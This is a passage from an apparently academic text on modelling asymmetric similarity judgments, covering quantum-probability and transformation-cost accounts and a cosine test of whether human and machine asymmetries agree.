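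A full match would require a rotation or reflection that moves each human subspace onto the corresponding machine subspace, and the human state onto the machine's state. All the similarities would then agree, whichever item comes first. They would also agree in context, because the model represents a context item as an extra projection before the comparison. To construct a machine subspace, the researcher could record a network's internal states for many descriptions of an item and find the main directions in which they vary. Epping and colleagues fitted a quantum model to people's colour ratings, but their test didn't include a machine.

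The number of parameters depends on how freely the researcher chooses the subspaces. Nine colours represented as lines in three dimensions need 18 numbers, and the state needs 2 more. Rotating everything together changes no similarity, so only 17 of these 20 parameters are free. Nine ordinary points in three dimensions have 21 free parameters after allowing for rotations and shifts.

If each of the nine colours could be either a line or a plane, however, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A researcher who tried them all could easily find one that made chance asymmetries look like differences in knowledge. Fixing the dimensions beforehand would be safer, for example based on how many characteristics people list for each item.

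The order of trials is another difficulty. In quantum theory, each judgment changes the person's state, so one comparison should affect the next. Yearsley and colleagues note that the model doesn't yet include this effect. A researcher who fits it to a long series of ratings has to assume that the person returns to the same state before each trial.

### Transformation cost

In 2003 Ulrike Hahn, Nick Chater and Lucy Richardson proposed that two things are similar if it is easy to transform the mental representation of one into that of the other. They measured difficulty by the length of the shortest set of instructions for the transformation. In their experiments, people generally rated items as less similar when more transformations separated them.

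The cost of a transformation can depend on its direction. Suppose adding a line to a letter costs 2 and removing one costs 1. Turning F into E costs 2, while turning E into F costs 1. Tversky's letter experiment suggests that F is more similar to a standard E than E is to a standard F. These costs predict this result if the transformation starts from the standard. The prediction reverses if the transformation starts from the other letter, or if removing a line costs more than adding one. As with the contrast model, the researcher needs a reason for these choices other than the judgments themselves.

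If the only transformations are adding and removing features, the cost is

*d(a,b)* = *r·f(A−B)* + *i·f(B−A)*

where *r* is the price of removing a unit of salience and *i* the price of adding one. This is the contrast model without shared features. Transformation cost says something new when other changes are available, such as moving, rotating or reversing parts. The patterns XXOO and OOXX differ in every position, but a single reversal turns one into the other.

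The transformation distance from *a* to *c* is the smallest total weight of the steps that turn *a* into *c*. One way to turn *a* into *c* is to turn it into *b* first, so this distance can't exceed the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*. (If distance is the length of the shortest instructions, joining two sets may add a small amount to this limit.) Transformation distances therefore satisfy composition and form an enriched category. They can't explain real violations of the triangle inequality unless people use different transformations or weights for different pairs.

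In a strict match, the person and the machine would use the same transformations with the same relative weights. In a weaker match, only the total weights for transforming each item into each other item would agree. Marjieh and colleagues ran part of such a test when they used edit distance to predict language models' similarity ratings of numbers. Edit distance gives every change the same weight, so it is symmetric. With separate weights for insertion and deletion, it would have one more parameter and could predict different ratings for "10 compared with 100" and "100 compared with 10". A researcher could estimate the two weights separately for people and for a model, then check whether the ratio of insertion to deletion is the same in both.

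Every new kind of transformation adds another parameter to estimate. If the researcher can invent transformations after seeing the data, the account can fit any table that satisfies composition, including any errors in it. For nine colours, the researcher could give each ordered pair its own transformation and use 72 parameters to reproduce 72 dissimilarities exactly. The account also adds little for single patches of colour, where the obvious transformation is a shift in hue, brightness or saturation that seems to contribute the same dissimilarity in both directions.

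### Testing for a shared direction

Keeping direction also keeps more of the noise. Suppose people and the machine have identical, symmetric true dissimilarities, and every rating has an independent error with variance 0.25. With the correct pairing, the average squared difference between corresponding entries is 0.5. Averaging the two directions first reduces it to 0.25. Two systems can therefore seem to match less well when direction is kept, even if the difference between them has nothing to do with direction.

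A more specific test asks whether the asymmetries themselves agree. The researcher first fixes the pairing of items, using known labels or the averaged tables, so that the search can't choose a pairing that fits the errors in the asymmetries. For each pair of items, let *k* be the human dissimilarity in one order minus that in the other, and *k′* the same difference for the machine. The agreement is the cosine

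*c* = Σ *kk′* / √(Σ *k*² · Σ *k′*²)

where the sums run over all pairs. The result is 1 if the asymmetries have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the three-item example, the human differences are −2, −2 and −2 and the machine's are −2, −2 and 2, so *c* = 4/12 = 0.33. An ordinary correlation would be misleading here because it subtracts the averages first. Those averages depend on which item of each pair the researcher happens to list first.

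Randomly swapping the two orders within each person's data, as in the earlier test of symmetry, shows what cosines chance would produce. Nine colours give 36 differences, and if these are independent, unrelated asymmetries typically produce cosines of about 0.17, positive or negative. Noise also limits how high the cosine can go. If half the variance in the human differences is error, a machine with exactly the right asymmetries will score about √0.5 = 0.71. The cosine between the differences from two halves of the human participants gives a benchmark for the machine's score.

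The researcher fits the quantum model and transformation cost to the data, so both also need to be tested on pairs left out of the fit. They should predict the asymmetries of those pairs better than a symmetric distance with one bias per item does. Colours may have few asymmetries to predict, since Epping and colleagues found few reliable order effects.
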